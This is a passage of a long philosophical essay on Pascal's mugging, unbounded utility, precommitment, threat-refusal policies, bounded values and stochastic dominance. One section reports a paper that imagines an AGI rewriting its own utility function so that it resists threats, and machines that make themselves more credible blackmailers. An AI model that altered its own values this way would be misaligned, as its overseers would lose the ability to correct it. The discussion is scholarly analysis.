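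An agent that fears ever greater harms can fall into the same trap. Suppose it faces 2ⁿ days of suffering, where n is the toss on which a coin first lands heads, and each day is equally bad. It will hear the result of a second gamble of the same kind, and can then pay $100 to face that result instead. The agent will pay whatever the result is, because any known number of days is better than a gamble with infinite expected suffering. But before it hears the result, the two gambles are equally bad, and paying to swap them seems pointless. The agent will therefore pay $50 not to hear the result, so that it doesn't go on to pay $100.

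### What has gone wrong

These stories adapt a puzzle that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy presented in 1997 and that David Chalmers later developed in a different form. In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002), Chalmers imagines two sealed envelopes, each containing a prize from a separate St Petersburg gamble. If someone opened either envelope, she would be disappointed and want the other one. It seems to follow that she should switch before opening hers, but by the same reasoning she should then switch back.

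Chalmers concludes that the inference is invalid. Preferring B for every possible value of A doesn't mean preferring B when the value of A is unknown. The expected gain from switching is a sum of infinitely many gains and losses, and the gains and the losses each have an infinite total. Every group of terms is positive if the terms are grouped by the value of A and negative if they are grouped by the value of B, so the result depends on the grouping, as it does with Mennen's series.

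This explains why Lin shouldn't swap tickets before hearing a result, but not what she should do afterwards, when she prefers the new ticket. Russell and Isaacs think her preferences are at fault. Suppose a question has finitely many possible answers, and an agent would prefer the same option whichever answer it learned. The statistician Leonard Savage made it an axiom of decision theory that the agent should also prefer that option before learning the answer. Lin breaks the corresponding rule for questions with infinitely many possible answers.

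They defend the extended rule with the same arguments that support Savage's. An agent that breaks either rule can pay to avoid free information, and can reject the advice of a friend who shares all its values and knows more than it does. It would be odd if these were faults only when a question has finitely many answers, since many ordinary questions, such as what you might see when you look out of the window, don't come with a finite list of answers. A critic can still reject both rules, but would then lose one of the main foundations of expected utility theory.

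The extended rule prohibits an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, or each at least twice as bad. It doesn't prohibit infinite values. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and uses the park only to break ties. Nobody can offer her a St Petersburg gamble, because there are only three outcomes and their values can't keep doubling.

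An agent with infinite disvalue could therefore avoid this kind of sure loss if it treats all infinite harms as equally bad and has bounded values for everything else. It is as exposed as Lin if it thinks that infinite suffering can always be twice as bad, or that there is always another harm infinitely worse than the last. In the second case, a gamble over those harms causes trouble whatever their exact probabilities are.

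### Deciding in advance

Lin would have no problem if she could decide at the start to listen and keep A, and then make herself stick to that decision. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends unbounded utility in this way. In its example, an agent has two tickets, A and B. Whatever A is worth, B is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that if A is worth $1, B is worth $2. The same holds with A and B swapped. If A is worth $4, the expected value of B is therefore (3/7 × 8) + (4/7 × 2), or about $4.57.

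The agent first learns the value of A. For a cent, it can then agree to an exchange in which it receives the difference if B is worth more and pays the difference if B is worth less. The dealer then erases the agent's memory of A's value, tells it what B is worth and offers the reverse exchange for another cent. Each offer has positive expected value when the agent considers it. If the agent accepts both, the exchanges cancel out and it loses two cents.

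An agent that could bind itself would commit to refusing both offers. Arntzenius and colleagues say that an agent that can't bind itself is unlucky but not irrational, since it makes no mistake in either round. They compare the agent to two friends who share their winnings but sit in separate rooms, each knowing the value of only one ticket. Both friends make a reasonable choice, and together they lose two cents.

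The ability to stop matters even more if the dealer never stops making offers. In another of their examples, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for every day he spends in Hell, to begin when he leaves Hell. Every evening the man accepts one more day in Hell for another two days in Heaven, and so he stays in Hell forever. Each extra day would be worthwhile if he stopped afterwards. He should consider which later offers he will accept. If he can bind himself, he can choose in advance a day to leave. There is no best day, but almost any would be better than never leaving.

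Russell and Isaacs regard such commitments as giving up, because under them Lin should follow decision theory only once, when she chooses her plan. The plan is also hard to carry out. If A pays $2, she has to turn down a new ticket that she now values more than any amount of money, only because she decided to before she knew what A would pay.

But other agents sometimes benefit from binding themselves too. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, a forum post, compares Lin's kind of problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if the driver can tell that he will pay on arrival. Paying gains him nothing once he is in town, so he needs to commit to it beforehand. If that need doesn't make him irrational, needing to make a commitment about lottery tickets may not be a decisive objection to unbounded utility. According to the post,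 though, commitments are messy and risky and probably wouldn't solve every problem of this kind, and bounded utility is a cleaner solution.

Binding also gives no protection against Freeman. An agent with unbounded utility and a fixed credence in Freeman's unlimited power would plan to pay him, because the gamble looks worth the price both before and after he offers it.

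## Muggers who choose whom to threaten

Freeman made his offer to everyone who read his post, so he didn't need to know how any particular reader would respond. A mugger who spends time or effort on each victim has a reason to look for people who will pay. If he can recognise them, how an agent responds to threats also affects how many it receives.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism and would accept Pascal's wager when the stakes are moral. But he thinks that people who maximise expected value may be able to escape the mugger, because the mugging requires someone acting strategically to get what he wants. He suggests that a decision rule that took more account of strategy could probably defeat the mugger, though he calls this speculation and proposes no rule. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also notes that Pascal's mugging involves an adversary, unlike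 some other cases of fanaticism.

### Removing the motive for a threat

Suppose a stranger really can make infinitely many people suffer, but he only wants money. Carrying out his threat would take some effort and earn him nothing. He will threaten an agent he expects to pay, but he has no reason to threaten one he knows will refuse. The agent that refuses keeps its $5, and the stranger never endangers anyone to get money from it.

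An agent that waits for the threat before deciding can't get this benefit. Once the threat is made, the agent will pay for any real reduction in the chance of infinite suffering, and a stranger who knows this will go to that agent first. The agent therefore has to adopt a policy of refusing threats beforehand and let muggers find out about it. Arnauld also wanted Pascal to plan ahead, but only to guard against Pascal's own errors about probability, whereas this policy works by changing what muggers do.

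Refusing in advance can prevent a threatened harm, but it helps much less with promises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that the threat version disappears if the agent commits to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Bostrom's mugger offers such a trade. If he really is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and knows that Pascal turns down all such offers, he will go elsewhere, and Pascal will lose 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal still has to decide how likely the man is to deliver, which is why the post calls this version epistemic.

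A mugger can exploit the difference by rewording his threat as an offer of rescue. He can say that infinitely many people are about to suffer for reasons unrelated to him, and that he will save them for $5. An agent that ignores only blackmail has to consider this offer. If it pays rescuers, every mugger will claim to be one, including those who secretly created the danger, but if it refuses them all, it also refuses anyone who could really have helped.

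Religious versions of the problem have the same ambiguity. In the discussion of *Extortion and Pascal's wager*, one commenter sees little difference between an offer of eternal bliss and a threat of eternal torment, since either would outweigh every other moral consideration. Another doubts that calling a deal extortion shows that one should reject it.

### Opportunists and committed threateners

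A policy of refusing to pay helps only against muggers who take it into account. Suppose two kinds of mugger can cause infinite suffering. Opportunists threaten only agents that would pay. Committed threateners threaten everyone, and carry out the threat against anyone who refuses, even if they gain nothing. Both kinds still cause the suffering for one payer in ten. The agent expects to meet at most one such mugger in its life. The table gives the agent's chance of infinite suffering under each policy, for three invented sets of credences.

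| Credence in meeting an opportunist | Credence in meeting a committed threatener | Chance of disaster if it pays | Chance of disaster if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1.01 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹² |

In the top row, an agent that pays is in danger from both kinds of mugger, because a tenth of them will betray it. Its chance of disaster is 0.1 × (10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁴) = 1.01 × 10⁻¹³. Opportunists don't threaten an agent that refuses, so its only danger is the 10⁻¹⁴ chance of meeting a committed threatener, which makes refusing about ten times safer than paying. The bottom row swaps the two credences, so paying is safer there by about the same factor. With infinite stakes, the agent should adopt whichever policy has the smaller chance of disaster.

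At this rate of betrayal, refusing is safer only if opportunists are more than nine times as common as committed threateners. The middle row barely meets this condition. If muggers betrayed one payer in a hundred, opportunists would have to be more than 99 times as common. If muggers always kept their word, paying would eliminate the danger, and no number of opportunists would make refusing safer.

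Genuine rescuers should be counted together with committed threateners, because if the agent turns a rescuer away, the disaster happens whatever the agent's reputation. Opportunists must therefore outnumber the two groups combined by nine to one.

The policy also has to be visible. Suppose some opportunists wrongly expect the agent to pay, threaten it, and carry out the threat when it refuses. In the top row, refusing is safer only if fewer than about 9% of opportunists make this mistake. An agent may be better off paying if people can't easily tell whether it will pay.

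The table leaves out ordinary liars because they can't cause any suffering, but they take money from an agent that is known to pay. This matters to an agent with infinite stakes if it has a better use for the money. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each dollar spent elsewhere lowers the probability of infinite suffering by 10⁻¹⁵. In the bottom row, a policy of paying lowers that probability by 8.99 × 10⁻¹³, which the agent could match by spending $899 elsewhere. Paying 180 liars $5 each would cost $900. So if a reputation for paying would attract that many liars over the agent's lifetime, it should adopt a policy of refusing, even though most of the muggers with real power are committed threateners.

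A harder problem arises if someone threatens the agent anyway. If everyone knows the agent refuses to pay, it can infer that the mugger isn't a well-informed opportunist. He is almost certainly a liar, but if not, he is a committed threatener, and paying him lowers the chance of disaster from certainty to one in ten. The agent has already gained whatever it could from its reputation, so by its own values, it should now pay. If opportunists can foresee this, they will treat it as a payer from the beginning. Like Lin with her lottery ticket, the agent needs a way to make itself stick to a plan it will later want to abandon.

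### Foolish lords and testing lords

Muggers with real power might also reward some policies. Stuart Armstrong considers this in *Testing lords over foolish lords*, a LessWrong post about beings who control the simulation we live in, whom he calls Lords of the Matrix. He separates two reasons for refusing a mugger. The agent's credences may make the deal a bad one, or people will seek the agent out and exploit it once they learn that it accepts such deals. The second reason can apply even if the agent agrees with the mugger's calculation.

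Armstrong divides the lords into foolish, sadistic and testing ones. An agent that commits to refusing loses out only with the foolish lords. The sadistic lords would never have offered it an acceptable deal, and the testing lords will offer it a better deal because of its commitment. The agent also avoids all the human swindlers. Armstrong concludes that refusing can be reasonable, depending on how likely the agent thinks each kind of lord is.

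For an agent with finite stakes, the protection from human swindlers may be quite valuable. An agent with infinite stakes has to decide by comparing the lords. If a deal with either kind of lord would spare the same infinite number of people, the agent should commit to refusing only if it thinks the commitment is more likely to win over a testing lord than to forfeit a deal with a foolish one. It has almost no evidence about this. A lord might just as well be testing for generosity and give the better deal to people who hand over their money. The many-muggers response has the same weakness.

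Armstrong says that strategy only matters when there is an opponent. If the offer came from a force of nature, such as a new theory of physics, he thinks the case for maximising expected utility might be quite strong. In the comments, he gives the example of an opportunity to help develop a theory that would let people create or reach parallel worlds. Whether the theory is true doesn't depend on anyone's policy. Another commenter adds that an agent can invent such hypotheses itself. It can wonder whether building a temple to a particular rock would bring happiness to 3↑↑↑3 people, and a stranger who suggests the idea provides hardly any evidence for it. An agent like this would be vulnerable to hypotheses it invented itself, even if it had a perfect defence against muggers.

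### Expecting a few muggings or endless ones

*Expected utility, unlosing agents, and Pascal's mugging* describes Armstrong's "unlosing agent", which can treat the mugger differently depending on the future it expects. The agent doesn't start with a complete set of utilities, and may even have circular preferences like those behind the money pump. Its overriding rule is not to lose pointlessly, so it remembers its past choices and refuses to pay for a trade that would only return it to where it began. The more choices it has to make, the more it resembles an expected utility maximiser.

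Armstrong applies this to Yudkowsky's mugger by supposing that the agent's credence in the threat is greater than 1/(3↑↑↑↑3). If the agent faced 3↑↑↑↑3 independent muggings, some of the threats would almost certainly be real, and it should pay every time. A forward-thinking agent therefore pays if it sees a significant risk of being mugged endlessly. If it expects only a few thousand muggings in its life, it refuses them all, because it will almost certainly never meet a real one. Armstrong compares this agent to one whose utility is unbounded in worlds with enormous numbers of muggings and bounded in all others.

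Commenters object that an agent trying to pay five dollars 3↑↑↑↑3 times would run out of money almost immediately. They also argue that the muggings are unlikely to be statistically independent, which was already a problem for the long-run argument for fanaticism. Finally, they argue that an agent that uses different utilities in different circumstances may violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. It may prefer X to Y when choosing between them directly, but prefer a half chance of Y to a half chance of X when the other half of both lotteries is the same.

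The rule also creates a bad incentive for strategic muggers. The agent pays when it expects to face muggers repeatedly, so a gang can benefit by convincing it that they will never leave it alone. The agent's expectations may even be self-fulfilling, at least on a modest scale, because paying attracts more muggers and refusing attracts few.

One commenter tries to get the same result without any unusual preferences. He says he believes in paying Pascal's muggers, but saves his money in case a later one threatens something far worse. The same worry applies to every mugger, so he never pays. This resembles the man in Purgatory who never leaves Hell. The argument works less well for infinite harms that are all equally bad, because a later mugger can't threaten a worse one. The agent then has a reason to save its money only if it expects to meet someone more credible.

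### Why a liar might tell an absurd story

An agent could doubt that swindlers would use a story about infinite suffering. Someone who wanted $5 could say that he had lost his bus fare, and far more people would believe him. If a liar would have chosen a more believable lie, the absurdity of the mugger's story might seem like a sign of honesty.

Research on email fraud suggests otherwise. In an advance-fee fraud, a stranger, often claiming to be a Nigerian lawyer, offers the victim a share of a fortune in return for help in moving it abroad, then asks for payments to complete the transfer. Most people recognise the scam at once. Cormac Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), argues that this helps the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but answering each reply takes work, and most people who reply to a plausible email will become suspicious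 before they pay. An absurd email puts these people off at the start, so the scammer spends his time on the most gullible.

The absurd story can earn the scammer more. In an invented example, each reply costs him $10 in effort, and each person who pays gives him $400.

| Story | Replies | People who pay | Income | Cost of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 | $8,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |
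| Absurd | 50 | 15 | $6,000 | $500 | $5,500 |

Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam, the more likely it is to* quotes Herley as saying that a less outlandish scam email would almost certainly bring more replies, including more from people who could be cheated, but would be less profitable overall.

An agent with infinite stakes is an ideal victim for a scammer of this kind. Most people walk away when they hear about infinite suffering, and anyone who stops to ask about probabilities shows that the stakes matter to them. The agent should therefore be careful about what it infers from an absurd story. Suppose that a genuine mugger would tell this story one time in a hundred. If the agent thinks that only one liar in a million would tell it, hearing the story multiplies the odds that the mugger is honest by 10,000. If one liar in ten would tell it, hearing the story divides those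 odds by ten. Herley's argument is a reason to prefer an estimate closer to one in ten.

Herley's explanation may be wrong about the emails themselves. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls it thought-provoking but notes that he has no data on which emails succeed. New scammers may copy a method that worked for friends and relatives. Those who live in Nigeria can also produce local documents and accomplices more cheaply than scammers in a country like Romania. In one case the article reports secondhand, the con artists received an American victim in government offices, with one of them playing a minister. The article suggests checking how many scammers falsely claim to be Nigerian, since the pretence would cost them extra.

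The explanation also fits some muggers better than others. It fits a swindler who founds an institute against infinite suffering and spends months cultivating each donor. It fits a man who wants $5 on the spot less well, because he loses hardly any time on people who refuse and so has little need to screen them.

Herley's model gives agents another reason to refuse. He shows that when potential victims become ten times rarer, an attacker may find a thousand times fewer of them, because searching among so many people who won't pay is no longer profitable. If enough agents refused, mugging might stop being worthwhile, which would also protect those who would have paid.

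### An agent that rewrites its own values

A human may be unable to make such a commitment believable, or to keep it when the threat comes. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that a machine might manage both by changing its utility function. They imagine an artificial general intelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate the paperclips there unless the machine gives him a tiny amount of resources. If the machine gives the threat a credence of even 10⁻¹², it will hand them over. It might therefore change its utility function so that giving in to muggers no longer maximises its utility.

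Miller and his co-authors give three conditions that would account for most changes of this kind. The machine must expect to do better by the standards of its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. A Lord of the Matrix may meet the last condition more easily than a swindler, since someone who runs the simulation could presumably inspect everything in it.

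An agent with infinite stakes would judge the change by its old fear of infinite suffering. In the top row of the earlier table, becoming a refuser lowers the chance of disaster from 1.01 × 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁴, so the agent should accept the change. In the bottom row, becoming a refuser raises the chance to 10⁻¹², so the agent should reject it.

Even in the top row, the agent has to be careful about which change it makes. If it stopped treating infinite suffering as infinitely bad, muggers could no longer exploit it this way, but it would also stop working to prevent such suffering. Suppose it has $1 million to spend, and each dollar lowers the probability of infinite suffering by 10⁻¹⁵. Spending it all would lower the probability by 10⁻⁹, roughly 11,000 times as much as the change would, so by its old standards the agent would do better to remain vulnerable.

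The agent could instead keep its concern for infinite suffering and add a penalty for giving in to threats. Miller and colleagues describe such a penalty in their discussion of blackmail. A finite penalty would fail, however large, because any real reduction in the chance of an infinite harm would outweigh it. The penalty would have to be infinite too, say −ω. But the agent would then dread ever paying a mugger as much as it dreads infinite suffering. A con man could offer to make it less likely to give in to muggers, and it would pay any finite price for a real reduction in that risk.

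A stranger possibility is to give muggers something harmless to threaten. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip machine makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which satisfies its original values. An agent worried about suffering could similarly make itself dread infinitely many paperclips. This would divert muggers only if they found the new threat more attractive than the old one, and an agent that kept its original fear would still be vulnerable to both threats.

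The agent would also need to define a threat precisely enough to build the definition into its values. Miller and colleagues consider a negotiator who refuses to accept less than $80 out of $100, which seems close to blackmail. They ask how this differs from a person who asks for $50, or a barista who won't hand over a coffee for less than $3.95. If the definition is too broad, the agent will turn down useful trades and genuine rescuers, but if it is too narrow, muggers will reword their demands to avoid it.

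Muggers can also change themselves. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine could become a better blackmailer by publicly making itself want to carry out its threats. An opportunist who does this becomes a committed threatener. He gains nothing from the change if the agent has already visibly committed itself to refusing, but if he visibly commits first, an agent with its old values will go on paying. If both commit before either can see what the other has done, he makes his threat, the agent refuses, and infinitely many people suffer.

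## Agents built to refuse: bounded values and ignored small chances

A commitment to refuse muggers is hard to keep because the agent still wants to pay when the threat comes. The agent would not need a commitment if its values or decision rule gave it no reason to pay. It could limit how bad it considers any outcome, or ignore very small probabilities. Either change also affects how it treats honest offers.

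### Fifty thousand good trades

In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen retells a story by Beckstead and Thomas. A woman has one year left to live when the devil offers her ten happy years instead, with a probability of 0.999. If the gamble fails, she dies at once. She accepts, and he offers her a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so it multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, she has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she almost certainly dies that night. If she had stopped after ten trades, she would have had a 99% chance of living ten billion years.

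The devil keeps his word and threatens nobody, so neither a leverage penalty nor a policy of refusing threats would help her. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept one of three things:

- Recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism: however tiny a payoff's probability, it can be better than a sure thing if it is large enough.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly "slight" is defined.
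- Non-transitivity: there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Suppose a payoff is certain. Unless timidity is true, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, so a series of improvements can end at any probability above zero, however small. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, which is recklessness. The series need not get stuck above some threshold with smaller and smaller steps, because once the probability is close to the threshold, one slight step reaches it and another passes it.

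Beckstead and Thomas are reluctant to give up transitivity. If the woman thinks every trade is an improvement but the final ticket is worse than her certain year, her preferences are circular, and the devil can charge her to go back to the start.

The same argument applies to harms. Suppose that a 0.999 chance of ten years of suffering is worse than one year for certain, that a 0.999² chance of a hundred years is worse still, and so on. Then a certain year of suffering is better than a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. An agent that accepts this would suffer for a year to avoid that chance, and would be even more willing to pay $5. An agent with transitive preferences can avoid this conclusion only by being timid about harms, which means sometimes accepting vastly more suffering in return for a slightly lower probability of it. Beckstead and Thomas think the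 objections to timidity are, if anything, stronger for harms than for benefits.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the trilemma in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people can do without decision theory, as they have for most of history, and can sometimes violate it without being irrational. If it leads to paradox when values are huge, they can set it aside. This is a sensible reply for someone who rarely thinks about huge values, but it is less useful to an agent that assigns infinite disvalue to an outcome, because nearly everything the agent does has some slight chance of affecting that outcome. It would have to set the theory aside almost all the time, and would then need some other way to decide.

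### A floor under suffering

An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when its values are unbounded, because then, however small a probability is, some payoff is large enough to make up for it. Bounded values prevent this, and Kosonen notes that standard axiom systems for expected utility typically require them.

Suppose an agent assigns a disvalue of N/(N + 10¹⁰) to N sufferers. The disvalue is 0 when nobody suffers and approaches 1 as N grows, and the agent assigns 1 to infinitely many sufferers.

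| Number of sufferers | Disvalue |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| 10¹² | 0.990 |
| 10¹³ | 0.999 |
| Infinitely many | 1 |

If the agent gives a stranger's infinite threat a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, refusing him adds at most 10⁻¹⁶ in expected disvalue, which is as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of one person suffering. If a charity can spare one person that suffering for $5,000, giving it $5 is worth about 10⁻¹³, a thousand times the most that paying the stranger could be worth. The agent therefore refuses without being certain that he is lying, and it can still respond to evidence. If its credence rose to one in a million, the threat would count for as much as 10,000 people suffering, and the agent would pay a great deal to prevent it.

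The drawback of this protection is that the agent hardly distinguishes between enormous disasters. Going from 10¹² to 10¹³ sufferers adds nine trillion people but raises the disvalue by less than 1% of the maximum. Suppose the agent has to choose between a trillion people suffering for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of infinitely many sufferers and a 1% chance of none. The certain disaster has a disvalue of 0.9901 and the gamble 0.99, so the agent takes the gamble. It would even give something up to get the gamble, since the difference of about 0.0001 matters as much to it as sparing a million people if nobody else were suffering.

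A lower floor would make these choices less extreme, but it would also weaken the agent's protection against muggers. If the agent replaced 10¹⁰ with 10²⁰ in its formula, it would treat ten trillion sufferers as almost ten times as bad as one trillion. But the stranger's threat would then count for as much as 10,000 sufferers even at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, and the agent would give him the $5.

A floor also makes the agent's choices depend on people it cannot affect. Sparing one person is worth about 10⁻¹⁰ when nobody else is suffering, but about 10,000 times less when a trillion others are. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories partly because events in remote regions of space and time can strongly affect which choice is best. The problem is worse in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people are already suffering, the disvalue is 1 and nothing the agent does can change it, which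 is Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis again.

This also lets the mugger pose as a rescuer, so a bounded scale protects a pessimistic agent less well than an optimistic one. Suppose the agent sees only a one-in-a-million chance that infinite suffering is not already on its way. Sparing one person matters only in that case, so it is worth 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶. If a stranger says he can call off the infinite suffering, and the agent gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, his offer is worth just as much. Since $5 given to the charity spares only a thousandth of a person, the agent should pay the stranger instead.

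### Rounding small chances down to zero

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a different remedy, which he calls Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The agent treats very small probabilities as zero and then maximises expected utility as usual. If it ignores everything below 10⁻¹⁵, it ignores the stranger's threat, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The agent can therefore value infinite suffering at −∞ and still ignore most people who try to exploit it.

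Critics object that the rule conflicts with dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose pressing a button has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing infinite suffering and no other effect. The agent sees no reason to press it. The agent could avoid this by using the ignored probabilities to break ties, but it would still face the related problem that many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

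Suppose the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.1%. One lottery has a 50% chance of paying nothing and a 50% chance of paying one of 1,000 different prizes between $1,000.00 and $1,009.99. Each prize has a probability of 0.05%, so the agent ignores them all and values the lottery at nothing. A second lottery pays $1 whenever the first pays a prize. The agent values this one at 50 cents and chooses it, even though the first lottery pays at least $1,000 every time the second pays $1. If all the prizes in the first lottery were exactly $1,000, the agent would correctly choose the first lottery.

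The agent could ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but states can be divided up too. If a coin is tossed 60 times, each possible sequence has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A rule that ignores all states with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ would ignore every one of these sequences, including the one that occurs.

A better version of the rule ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small amount of probability at each end. This solves the problem of the 1,000 prizes, because dividing an outcome into slightly different ones hardly changes the ranking. But it doesn't protect an agent that already thinks infinite suffering is fairly likely. Suppose the agent's credence in infinite suffering is 10% if it refuses the stranger and 10⁻¹⁶ lower if it pays. If it ignores the worst 10⁻¹⁵ of probability in each option, almost all of the 10% remains,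 and so does the full difference between the options. With infinite stakes, that difference is enough to make the agent pay.

Kosonen warns that alternatives to fanaticism can be vulnerable to money pumps, and ignoring small probabilities is one example. Suppose the agent again ignores anything below one in a thousand. It owns a ticket with a 1% chance of reaching a second draw, where the ticket has a 5% chance of winning $1 million. The overall chance of winning is one in 2,000, so the agent considers the ticket worthless. For a 10-cent fee, a dealer offers to swap it for a ticket that pays $100 if the second draw takes place. The new ticket is worth $1 to the agent, so it accepts.

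If there is no second draw, the agent has lost 10 cents. If there is one, the dealer offers to return the original ticket for another dollar. That ticket now has a 5% chance of winning $1 million, which is far too large to ignore, so the agent accepts and ends up with its original ticket and $1.10 less. Either way, it would have done better to keep the ticket. An agent that looked ahead could avoid this by refusing the first exchange, but it would then be keeping a ticket it considers worthless, because it knows it will change its mind.

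An agent with infinite stakes can change its mind even more abruptly. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, it gives the stranger nothing. If he performs a trick that only one fraud in a thousand could manage, its credence rises to about 10⁻¹³, which is above the threshold, and it gives him everything it has. The same trick would make the bounded agent willing to pay up to about a thousand times as much as before.

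Kosonen also describes a rule based on knowledge instead of a threshold. The agent ignores any outcome it knows will not happen, then maximises expected utility. An agent following this rule refuses the mugger if it knows he is lying. But most people who refuse him would also say that his story might just possibly be true, and it is unclear whether they can say this and still know that it is false.

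### Forbidding only what is clearly worse

A weaker theory would allow the agent to refuse the stranger but not require it to. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) bases such a theory on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's example, one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket isn't better in every state, since it pays nothing on heads. But it stochastically dominates the first, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2.

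Nearly all decision theorists agree that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney proposes that any option that is not dominated is permissible. This seems far too lenient. It would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save somebody.

Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are very uncertain how much there is already, and this background uncertainty is added to whatever their choice produces. He proves that with enough uncertainty of the right kind, an option with a higher expected value dominates its rivals. Dominance requires much more uncertainty if the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme payoff.

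A simple model shows how this applies to an infinite threat. Suppose the total value elsewhere follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Its scale is a million lives, so the total has an even chance of being within about 700,000 lives of the peak. Suppose also that the $5 is worth a thousandth of a life and that paying would remove the danger completely. A thousandth of a life is a billionth of the scale, so losing the $5 reduces the agent's chance of reaching any given level of value by at most one part in a billion. Refusing reduces its chance of reaching every finite level by a fraction equal to its credence in the threat.

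If the agent's credence in the stranger's threat is above about 10⁻⁹, refusing is worse at every level, so the agent must pay. If it is lower, refusing gives a slightly better chance of reaching the highest levels, so the agent may keep its money. For example, it may refuse at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, even though the threatened harm is infinite. This cutoff comes from the agent's uncertainty about the world and is not chosen arbitrarily.

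But the threshold falls as the uncertainty grows. With a scale of 10¹⁵ lives, the agent would have to pay in response to any threat with a credence above about 10⁻¹⁸, so it would have to give the stranger his $5. An agent that is unsure whether the universe contains billions or quadrillions of lives may well be that uncertain. Kosonen notes that stochastic dominance can therefore require fanatical choices. Tarsney acknowledges that it seems odd for uncertainty about distant matters to affect what a person must do here, though he defends the idea. His theory also never forbids paying merely because a threat is unlikely to be real, so an agent inclined to pay muggers may keep doing so.

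### A planet that should not matter

Wilkinson thinks avoiding fanaticism is harder to defend than accepting it. One of his main arguments combines stochastic dominance with the idea that an agent's choice should not depend on what happens in places it cannot affect. Kosonen's version concerns the distant planet Kepler-186f and works with small numbers.

Suppose a safe option creates one happy life for certain, and a risky option has a 19% chance of creating ten and otherwise creates none. The agent cannot influence the planet Kepler-186f, but it knows that the number of happy lives there depends on the same chance event. If the risky option would succeed, there will be none. Otherwise there will be between one and nine, and each of these numbers has an overall chance of 9%. The table shows the total on both planets.

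| Probability | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1 | 10 |
| 9% for each total | 2, 3, 4, ..., 10 | 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 |

Both options give at least a 9% chance of every total from 1 to 10. They differ only in the remaining 10%, where the safe option gives 1 and the risky option gives 10. The risky option therefore stochastically dominates the safe one. If Kepler-186f should make no difference to the choice, the risky option must also be better when the agent leaves that planet out. The same argument works for any probability, however small, as long as the prize is large enough. With suffering lives in place of happy ones, it shows that a small harm for sure is better than a tiny chance of a large enough one, which is the reasoning a mugger relies on.

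Anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance must therefore let distant facts affect their choice. Wilkinson uses this to update Derek Parfit's Egyptology Objection, according to which nobody should need to research the lives of the ancient Egyptians before making a moral decision today. Wilkinson's related Indology Objection is that people who reject fanaticism may have to make judgments they know they would abandon if they learned more, no matter what they learned.

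Russell identified a weakness in these arguments. The principle that distant places don't matter conflicts with stochastic dominance when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose somebody tosses a dime until it lands heads, on toss n, and two planets each receive 2ⁿ happy lives. In a second arrangement, a penny decides which planet receives just one life, and the other receives 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each planet, considered alone, then faces a gamble that gives 2ⁿ − 1 lives instead of 2ⁿ with the same probabilities, which is clearly worse. If each planet can be judged separately, the second arrangement is worse overall, even though the total number of lives is always the same.

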